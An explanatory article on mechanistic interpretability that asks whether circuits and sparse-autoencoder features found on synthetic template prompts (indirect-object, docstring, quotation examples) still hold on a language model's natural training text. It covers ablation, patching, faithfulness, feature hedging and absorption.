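# Testing whether circuits found on synthetic text hold on a model's training distribution

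## Circuits, features and the text they are found on

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. For a language model, they often propose a circuit, which is a small set of the model's components and the connections between them, as the cause of a particular behaviour. They usually look for circuits using short artificial prompts written to produce the behaviour every time. The model, however, learned from a huge and very different collection of web pages, books, articles or code. A circuit that explains the model's output on the prompts may explain much less of its output on that text.

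### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms of the residual stream, a long list of numbers at each token position. The list starts as a learned code for the token, and every layer adds something to it.

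Layers come in pairs. The first of each pair is an attention layer, made of several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. It computes the values of a set of neurons from the stream and adds a weighted sum of them back. Only the heads, therefore, move information from one token to another. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits. The values computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

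Every component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so a researcher can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects two components when the later one uses the earlier one's output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a part of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use the working definition of a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the outcome. Both definitions depend on a task, which the model receives as a set of texts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) states explicitly that a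 circuit describes what some weights do for one task on one distribution of inputs, and that the same weight can take part in many other circuits.

### Features

Neurons make awkward units for such a graph. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, came across a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and it has a numerical activation at every token. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the activation of feature i as

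fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a vector of learned weights, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and the maximum turns every negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here dᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of feature i. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations. The penalty drives most activations to exactly zero at any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

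A feature fires at a token when its activation there exceeds a stated threshold, usually zero. Recording only whether the feature fires at each token makes firings easy to count but discards their strength.

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits out of features in a small open model, Pythia-70M, and their SAEs left between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. They kept this remainder in the graph as separate error nodes, so some of their circuits run partly through nodes that nobody can interpret. An SAE also learns its dictionary from activations on some body of text, so the analysis already depends on a choice of text before anyone looks for a circuit.

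### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

A feature or a head may be active whenever a behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. Researchers test for this by ablation, replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They used the average instead. Mean ablation erases what varies across the texts used to compute the average and keeps what is constant in them, so what it removes depends on which texts are used. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, averaged over their models' training text, while Wang and colleagues averaged over specially altered prompts.

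Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a second prompt, which the researcher chooses to differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model. The first run stores the activations on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the first run. If the model outputs "Paris" in the third run but not the second, that component probably matters to the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and making the corrupted prompt by swapping words. The other common method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which they suspect puts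 the model into states that ordinary text does not produce. In one test on GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word-swapping.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call patching from the clean prompt into the corrupted one denoising. Noising tests whether the behaviour needs a component, and denoising tests whether restoring the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. The two tests can give different results. If an output requires two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

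Faithfulness is a property of the whole circuit: how closely the model's output is preserved when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Marks and colleagues calculate it as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is an average score over a dataset, C is the circuit running alone, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 that it does no better than nothing at all. Small circuits can fall well short. One that Marks and colleagues kept to 86 nodes, so that they could label it by hand, scored 0.21. A high score has its own weaknesses, because an average can hide failures on individual prompts and because models contain spare parts. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the heads that seemed to deliver the answer in their task, the score dropped by only 5 percent: other heads had taken over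 the work.

### Why the prompts are synthetic

That task is the standard example of a synthetic corpus, meaning text generated from templates or rules so that the behaviour under study occurs in a controlled form. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on prompts like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

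The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure gets there: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that works roughly this way. Some heads detect the repeated name, others keep later heads from attending to it, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. With everything else ablated, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's score. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but the task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, from May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)

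 chose it because the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the template varies along controlled dimensions.

Because the right answer is known, a researcher can score a prompt by subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of 100,000 generated sentences. Wang and colleagues also paired each prompt with a counterfactual that uses three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name that determines the answer. Every name, place and object is one token long, so the two versions line up position by position. Ordinary text has no such matched counterfactuals. Every prompt also calls for an indirect object, so an average over the set measures only that behaviour, whereas an average over ordinary text would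 include many tokens to which it is irrelevant.

The same control also removes much, starting with variety of wording. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for the places and objects. In nearly all the templates, two people are together somewhere and one gives the other something. None of the prompts has a name of several tokens, a third person in the scene, a pronoun, or the simple reordering "John gave Mary a drink".

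The template also lacks competing cues. Only one name occurs twice, so repetition always identifies the right answer. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, both names occurred twice, and GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 percent of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, this happened 0.4 percent of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. In the prompts with the extra sentence about Mary, the heads that normally suppress the repeated name attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". That pattern does not occur in the original prompts or the three-name versions, and Wang and colleagues did not explain it.

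Most sentences have no indirect object to supply, but the circuit's heads still run on them. On the template prompts, one head attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. On ordinary web text, Wang and colleagues saw it attend strongly to the current token, and to an earlier occurrence only when that token was a repeated name. Most of the heads that copy names also helped to continue repeated strings of random tokens. A label such as "name mover" therefore describes the part of a head's behaviour that the template elicits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, in general, patching results rest on a particular distribution of prompts and do not show how the model behaves outside it.

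### The text a model learned from

A model's training distribution is the text it learned from, with each kind in its original proportion. Nobody can run a circuit analysis on all of it, so researchers use a natural corpus, which is a sample of the training text or the closest public stand-in for it.

Researchers can get the actual training text for Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes. Its developers trained one set of models on The Pile, a 300-billion-token collection of English text that mixes scientific articles, code, patents, subtitles and emails, and a second set on a copy of about 207 billion tokens with near-duplicates removed (*Pythia*, 2023). *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that the processed training data are public, and that the developers confirmed they had not trained on The Pile's original validation set. Researchers can therefore choose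 between text that Pythia was trained on and text of the same kind that it was not. They can also use the public data to control synthetic prompts more finely. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in The Pile, then built copying prompts for Pythia out of common or rare tokens.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a corpus called WebText, but published neither the corpus nor the code used to build it. According to *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for the later public dataset OpenWebText2, OpenAI collected pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, up to December 2017. It excluded Wikipedia and used undisclosed cleaning rules to remove duplicates and non-English pages. *OpenWebText* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) is an open replication of WebText and serves as the natural corpus for GPT-2. Statistics computed on it therefore only approximate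 those of GPT-2's training distribution.

Moving from a synthetic corpus to a natural one is a distribution shift, meaning a change in the kinds of input and their frequencies. In machine learning, the term often refers to giving a trained model unfamiliar text. Here the synthetic templates are the unfamiliar text. Because the model's weights and the SAE are fixed, the same passage always yields the same feature activations. Any difference in activations between the two corpora must therefore come from which passages they contain and how often each appears. Such a difference can arise even when the feature responds to each kind of passage in the same way, because the mixture of passages has changed.

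### Quotation marks, real and invented

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, forcing most of the weights to zero, and found a circuit simple enough to follow from end to end. They wrote 20 tasks by hand, each a choice between two next tokens. The circuit performs one of these tasks, which is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value forward, which selects the matching mark. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the mechanism's four components to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues then examined the circuit's nodes on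 the whole training distribution and found that some kept a single exact meaning while others did not.

A simpler pair of features, invented for this example, illustrates the statistics. Feature A fires at tokens inside an open quotation. Feature B, in a later layer, fires at tokens where the model predicts a closing quotation mark next. In the proposed circuit, A helps make B fire, and B raises the logit of the closing mark.

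The synthetic corpus for this pair consists of sentences such as: The guard said, "The gate is open." Each sentence contains one short, complete quotation. A fires from the opening mark up to the full stop, and B fires at the full stop, just before the closing mark. The natural corpus is a sample of The Pile, where a quotation may run for several paragraphs, sit inside another quotation or be left unclosed by mistake. The quotation mark may also stand for inches or mark off a string in code, and long stretches of text contain no quotations.

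## What it means for a circuit to hold on other text

A researcher who finds the quotation circuit on the synthetic sentences and then reports that it "holds" on The Pile could mean any of six things, and different evidence would refute each one. Several of these meanings depend on eligible positions, which are the tokens where the circuit's stated trigger is present, so the circuit should act. For the quotation circuit, these are the tokens inside an open quotation.

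| Claim | In the quotation example | What would refute it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: the behaviour occurs in natural text | The model closes quotations in The Pile | Hardly any eligible positions, or wrong predictions at them | A count of eligible positions, and the model's score there |
| Response: each component responds to the same inputs | A fires inside quotations and nowhere else | A fires elsewhere, or stays silent in some kinds of quotation | Random samples of A's firings and of eligible positions |
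| Association: the statistical link between components persists | B fires more often where A fires | B fires as often without A as with it | Joint firing counts and correlations |
| Contribution: the components' causal effect persists | Ablating A weakens B and lowers the logit of the closing mark | Ablating A at eligible positions changes neither | Ablation and patching in natural text |
| Main role: the stated role is the component's main role across all text | Most of A's effect on the output concerns quotations | Most of A's activity or effect lies elsewhere | A random sample of everything the component does, sorted by kind |
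| Rediscovery: a fresh search on natural text finds the same components | A search on passages from The Pile returns A and B | The search returns other components, and repeated searches on one corpus differ much less | Repeated searches on both corpora |

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott considers the related question of when two different models have the same circuit. He proposes comparing what the circuits do, when they appear in training, which layers they occupy, how their parts relate to each other, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. With one model and two corpora, the layers, training history and weights are necessarily the same, so only what the circuit does and how its parts relate can differ.

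### Cases where one claim holds and another fails

A researcher can't test most of the other claims without eligible positions. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of OpenWebText and thought that the indirect-object task, in its exact form, was marginal to that text. Widening the trigger to any sentence with a repeated name would give more cases, but it would also change the claim being tested.

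A component can respond reliably on templates but much less clearly on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head seemed to attend from a place name to a place that didn't belong with it. They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, although one was in a different country. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country name to the foreign city than to any other city. The pattern was messy in ordinary passages. Some weren't about places at all, and others linked places in a single region with no odd one out.

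In one puzzling passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a stray "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had written Zambia-related features onto the "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. So the head was still responding to a mismatch between countries, but one visible only in the activations. A researcher who had defined eligible positions by the words alone would have scored this case as a failure. Scoring a failure as a success is also possible, because researchers have seen neurons in BERT, an older language model, appear to encode different concepts on different corpora.

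A correlation between features A and B also doesn't establish that A contributes to B. They could fire together throughout The Pile because an earlier feature drives both, in which case ablating A would do nothing to B. A could also contribute to B without any correlation. In a corpus made up entirely of quoted speech, A would fire at every token, so its firing could not correlate with anything, yet ablating it might still stop B from firing. If ablating A leaves B unchanged, A may still normally contribute, because backup heads may take over when it is removed, as they did in the indirect-object task.

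A circuit's components may matter in natural text even if the account of how they work together is wrong. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes such a case. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the second "urs" the head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. On the standard account, a head in the layer below copies each token's identity to the next position, so the earlier "ley" carries a record that "urs" came before it. The induction head finds that record by matching it with the current token.

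The test used a two-layer attention-only model on OpenWebText, at tokens after which repetition tends to help prediction. The researchers measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads contributed to the model's predictions. The researchers then kept only the inputs considered important in the standard account and took everything else from unrelated text. This reversed only 35 percent of the increase in loss.

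Restricting only what the heads copy left 90 percent of the difference restored, compared with 79 percent for restricting only what they match at the earlier position and 51 percent for restricting only what they search with at the current position. A revised account recovered 86 percent by letting the heads use the last three tokens and allowing for lower heads that attend to other copies of the current token. Someone who had tested only whether the induction heads matter on web text would have reported that the circuit holds and missed most of these details.

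### Head 1.4 and the docstring circuit

The fullest example of a correct circuit with a misleading label comes from a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers. Its training data included about 22 billion tokens, roughly 4 billion of them Python code. Researchers searched the code for predictions that this model made much better than a similar three-layer model did, and found one in docstrings, the descriptions at the top of functions. Starting from real code gave them some evidence that the behaviour occurs in natural text before they wrote a template.

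One docstring convention gives each argument of the function its own line, beginning with ":param". In simplified form, a prompt looks like this:

```
def port(self, path, load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The next token should be "files", because "files" follows "size" in the definition. On plain versions of the task, the model was right about 75 percent of the time. The researchers then added extra arguments, such as "path" here, so that counting lines or picking the first unused name would give a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 56 percent, compared with a chance level of 17 percent.

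Patching revealed the following steps. Heads have two numbers, layer and position within the layer, both counted from zero.

1. In the definition, at the comma after "size", head 1.4 attends back to "size" and copies information about it to the comma.
2. Head 2.0 copies that information from the comma to "files", so the position of "files" now carries a record of the name before it.
3. In the docstring, at the last "param", head 1.4 attends to the token that followed the previous "param", which is "size", and copies information about it to the current position.
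4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use this to find "files" in the definition, and copy it to the output.

Head 1.4 thus acts as a "fuzzy previous token head" in the definition, where it attends to the last few tokens, and as an induction head in the docstring. The researchers kept eight heads, including these four, and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from different prompts. The reduced model was right 42 percent of the time, which covers about 64 percent of the gap between chance and the full model's accuracy. With three more heads, it was right 58 percent of the time.

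To see what switches head 1.4 between its two behaviours, the researchers placed the same token before and after three random words. When that token was "param", the head attended mostly as an induction head would. When it was a comma, the head attended to itself and the last few tokens. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker that opens every text, which the researchers took to mean it was inactive. The head's behaviour evidently depends on more than the current token. When the words before the second comma included an equals sign, the head switched back to induction, perhaps because Python arguments can have default values, as in "size=None".

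A second group then studied what head 1.4 does on the model's training distribution. They drew 5,000 prompts at random from its web text and code, which gave about 5 million attention rows. A row is the set of weights the head places on the positions available to one token. The group wrote rules for a few simple behaviours and assigned a row to one of them only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 percent of the row's attention.

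The head most often attended to a few preceding tokens. The second most common result was inactivity, meaning attention to the markers at the start or end of a text, and the third was rows that fitted none of the rules. Some rows mixed previous-token attention with induction. The unclassified rows also showed patterns. For line breaks followed by three or seven spaces, about 87 percent of rows fitted no rule. The group believed that in most of these, the head attended from one line's indentation to an earlier, larger indentation. At the token "width", the head seemed to attend to recent arithmetic symbols.

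These counts weight every row equally, whether or not the head's output affected the prediction. The group therefore chose three behaviours and wrote prompts for each, modelled on code in the training data. They forced the head, one position at a time, to attend only to the opening marker, and measured how well the model still predicted the obvious next token.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Prompts | Correct token ranked first, intact | After ablation | Mean probability of correct token, intact | After ablation |
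|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attention to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attention to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Ablation at any other position had little effect. The head therefore does at least three things that the model's predictions can depend on, and one of them, matching indentation, plays no part in the docstring circuit. However, the attention rows come from natural text while the ablations use new templates, so the study does not show how often each behaviour matters in training text.

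In docstrings, head 1.4 can do exactly what the four steps describe, so none of this contradicts the docstring circuit. But we can't infer that head 1.4 is an induction head in general just because it acts as one in docstrings. Researchers often make this kind of inference, since they tend to name heads after a single task. Copy suppression is an exception, because researchers assigned this role to a GPT-2 head after studying it on the whole training distribution.

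### Several roles, or one role described too narrowly

Heads like 1.4 also occur in other models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines every head in GPT-2 small and estimates that at least 90 percent of them have several unrelated roles. Judging from two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a head's label can be wrong in different ways.

Earlier work had identified one of them as a line-width head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and so helps the model compute the length of the current line. Luger and colleagues examined its attention across general text and found two more behaviours. The head also attends from later pieces of a long word to earlier ones, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the second token of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1". When they projected the head's activations onto the directions in which those activations varied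 most, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The description of the year behaviour was still incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that nothing in their earlier inspection had suggested.

The other head was known for multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label. In general text, none of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to do something similar but broader in those passages, copying whatever content the model had marked as relevant to what came next. The activations formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head has a single general role but were not sure, because they lacked a description precise enough to check against each passage. This is a general problem for the main-role claim,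 because a label like "selects relevant content" fits so many passages that hardly any observation could refute it.

### All possible inputs, or the inputs the model meets

A circuit could pass every test on the training distribution and still fail on text unlike anything in it. Researchers disagree about how much such a failure should matter. They debated this in a forum exchange about the work of Elhage and colleagues, who had described a one-layer attention-only transformer as a collection of simple rules readable directly from the weights. One kind of rule, the skip-trigram, has the form "A … B → C", meaning that if the current token is B and A occurred earlier, the score of C changes by a fixed amount.

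A critic objected that such rules can't describe even some very simple models. Take four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. Skip-trigrams add up, so the score of T minus the score of F must be a sum of separate contributions: a or b for the first letter, c or d for the second, and a constant k for Q. The four strings then require:

a + c + k > 0 and b + d + k > 0

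a + d + k < 0 and b + c + k < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives a + b + c + d + 2k > 0, and adding those in the second line gives a + b + c + d + 2k < 0. These contradict each other, so no set of skip-trigrams can do the task, though a one-layer transformer with two heads can. One head attends almost entirely to B whenever B is present, and then writes nothing. Because its attention weights sum to one, this leaves almost no attention for C or D. When B is absent, the head attends to C or D and writes T or F. The other head handles the strings that begin with B.

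The critic concluded from this that a model's internals depend so closely on its data that interpretability researchers should accept the dependence and build their explanations around it. For example, a head that suggests related nouns in news articles might, in Python files, attend to Python keywords instead and write nothing. Someone who read the head's noun rules from its weights would wrongly think they applied in Python too.

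An author of the original framework accepted the example but defended the aim of a "global" explanation with an analogy to proteins. One protein can block another by binding more strongly to the same target. With a table of binding strengths, a chemist can predict what will happen in any mixture, including one that nobody has tried. A table of which proteins block each other in practice, which the author called the "on distribution story", is simpler and shows what usually matters, but it may fail in an unusual mixture. The author was mainly concerned with whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training data, where the second kind of explanation would be of little use.

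The author still saw uses for data. Recordings of a running program help people reverse-engineer it, and only a distribution can separate useful rules from accidental ones. The author suggested starting with the global explanation and then applying it to a distribution, as a chemist who knows which proteins occur together can work out which ones will block each other.

The sharpest complaint was about narrow distributions. In the early days of Anthropic, the author had studied language models on arithmetic expressions alone and quickly found patterns. These explanations failed on the full training distribution, where the components often mainly did other things. The author admitted that the investigation was casual, but it still suggests that the two sides disagree less about template prompts than about the larger question. The critic wanted explanations tied to the data a model receives,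 which templates represent poorly. The author was reluctantly willing to base some explanations on the entire training distribution, given a strong theoretical reason to expect them to generalize. Both views imply that a circuit found on templates needs to be checked on natural text.

Another participant asked whether the well-known account of induction heads also describes only one distribution, since those heads do things other than induction. The author replied that induction is at least the primary job of most of these heads, based on informal inspection of many random examples. The author also distinguished a component with several jobs from one with a single job that has been described badly. If a supposed golden-retriever detector responds to floppy ears on several breeds, the description was wrong, but the detector still has a single job. The multiple-choice head in Claude 3.5 Haiku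 may be a similar case, but the line-width head is not.

More recent work gives the critic some support. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an attempt to interpret a one-layer transformer globally by calculating the direct effect of every token, position and feature on the others and on the output. The largest effect of the token "IN" on the output was to promote "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this connection changes a prediction there, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers think it arises because many connections must share a limited residual stream. They scored each connection by how much it changed the model's output probabilities over about 537 million tokens of training text. Deleting the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01.

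Researchers needed the training text to tell that the "utions" connection was useless, because its size didn't show this. The connection is still part of the model, though, and might change the output on unusual text, where fewer other connections outweigh it. Relying on data can also make researchers miss connections that matter. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two never fire together, so a researcher who discards every connection between features that don't fire together will discard the connection that prevents the firing.

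## Whether a feature keeps its meaning from one corpus to another

Suppose feature A fires on 10 percent of tokens in both the synthetic and the natural corpus. The matching rates are informative only if A detects the same thing in both. On a new kind of passage, A may fire for a different reason or not fire at all, so a label based on one corpus may be wrong for the other.

### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave the first clear warning that a feature may not keep its meaning from one corpus to another. They studied BERT, a Google model that can represent a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number in the last layer as a neuron. They used the common method of finding the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what those sentences have in common. They did this separately on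 four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 random samples from across Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with dates and reported events, such as an air battle in 1940 and plans for a football stadium in 2006. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each reading looks convincing by itself, and someone who saw only one corpus would have no reason to suspect the other two readings.

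To find out how common this was, two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences had a pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. However, both also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

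Part of the explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction lie in a different part of that space for each corpus. Sentences that lie close together also tend to be about similar things, so the furthest ten probably share a topic wherever they lie. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

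Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, moving in a particular direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. If it is dataset-level, the direction works only in the region where one corpus lies. If it is local, there is no such direction, but sentences about mathematics form a cluster, and the ten sentences that most activate a neuron may fall inside it by chance.

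The top examples from one corpus can't separate these cases, but the full range of activations gives more evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In a single corpus, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7 percent of neuron-token pairs. Between 23 and 30 percent of pairs had one in any single corpus, but only 1.9 percent had one in all four. Most trends found in one corpus therefore did not hold in all four, but 1.9 percent is still far more than chance would produce across four independent corpora, so some global directions probably exist.

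Researchers later built SAEs to replace mixed units like BERT's neurons, ideally with features that each respond to a single concept. Whether a feature does so depends partly on the text used to produce the SAE's training activations.

### How correlated concepts merge

An SAE with too few features can't give every concept its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that it mixes the leftover concepts into the features it has whenever the concepts are correlated in its training text. They call this feature hedging.

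In their simplest case, an SAE has one feature and the text has two concepts. In one version, the first concept occurs alone at 30 percent of tokens, both occur together at 10 percent, and neither occurs at the rest. The second concept never occurs alone. Each concept adds a vector of length one to the activations, and the two vectors are at right angles. If we leave out the offsets and the sparsity penalty, and let the encoder and decoder share one direction, we can work out the best direction by hand:

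1. If the feature points exactly along the first concept, the SAE reconstructs the tokens with only that concept perfectly. At the tokens with both, it loses the second vector entirely, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.
2. If the feature tilts toward the second concept, to 0.96 times the first vector plus 0.29 times the second, the error at tokens with only the first concept rises from 0 to about 0.08. At tokens with both, it falls from 1 to about 0.45. The average error is 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.07.

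The tilted feature has the lower error, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for this case and found the minimum at a mixture of this kind. Adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum.

On the training text, the mixture does little visible harm because the feature still fires only where the first concept is present. On text where the second concept occurs alone, the feature's activation is 0.29 instead of zero, so it fires there too unless a negative offset suppresses it. A firing count treats this weak activation the same as a full one.

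When the two concepts were negatively correlated in training, the feature instead acquired a negative component of the second. On text where they often occur together, such a feature would activate too weakly and might fall below the threshold. A strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing for concepts that merely tended to occur together.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small open models, using 250 million tokens of The Pile. They then added 64 features to a copy of each SAE and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old feature had absorbed part of a concept that now had its own feature, its decoder direction should shift along the new feature's direction. The old features did shift this way, by more than random directions would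 explain. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer but still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. This shows that what a feature represents depends on which other features the dictionary has room for, though they didn't measure how many of a feature's firings are affected.

### How a specific feature silences a general one

Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire at the token "short". But the sparsity penalty is lower when fewer features fire, so the SAE can learn to include the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature and keep the general feature silent there, with no loss in reconstruction quality. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption and reports it in every language-model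 SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. Feature 1085 had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Ablating feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but ablating what was left of the feature after removing its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

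A later experiment suggests how much this kind of gap can matter for a circuit. Researchers gave a Gemma model 5,000 prompts that asked for the first letter of a word beginning with E. On average, two features contributed about ten times as much to the answer as any other. But in roughly 20 percent of the prompts, a different feature contributed the most, as with the token "Env". A circuit with only the two main features would therefore leave out the most important feature in about a fifth of the prompts.

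It is less clear that absorption caused this. An absorbing feature should contain some of the general feature's direction, as the feature for "short" did. But in 94 percent of the failures on E, the substitute was almost at right angles to both main features. The researchers suggested that it might be a backup that activates when the main features don't, but they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, the size of the gap depends on which words the prompts contain, and a template with a short word list could miss it entirely.

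In the quotation example, suppose that someone trained the SAE on novels and Python files. Conversational wording occurs there only inside quotations, so hedging could mix it into feature A. Strings in code could have their own feature, which might silence A through absorption. The synthetic corpus has 1,000 tokens inside quotations, all in ordinary prose. The natural sample also has 1,000, but 300 of them are in code strings. It also contains 400 tokens of conversational wording outside quotation marks, in emails and subtitles. The invented counts would look like this:

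| Version of feature A | Firings in synthetic corpus | Firings in natural corpus | Errors in natural corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| With hedging | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 firings outside quotations |
| With absorption | 1,000 | 700 | 300 silent tokens inside quotations |
| With both | 1,000 | 1,100 | 400 false firings and 300 silent tokens |

All four versions look the same on the synthetic corpus, so more work on the templates wouldn't reveal the problem. On the natural corpus, the version with the most errors has the count closest to the ideal, because the two kinds of error largely cancel. A researcher might also misread the silent tokens as evidence that the circuit doesn't operate in code, when another feature is supplying the same information to B.

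Choosing a different dictionary size doesn't solve this. Hedging gets worse in smaller dictionaries and absorption gets worse in larger ones.

### What changes with the SAE's training text

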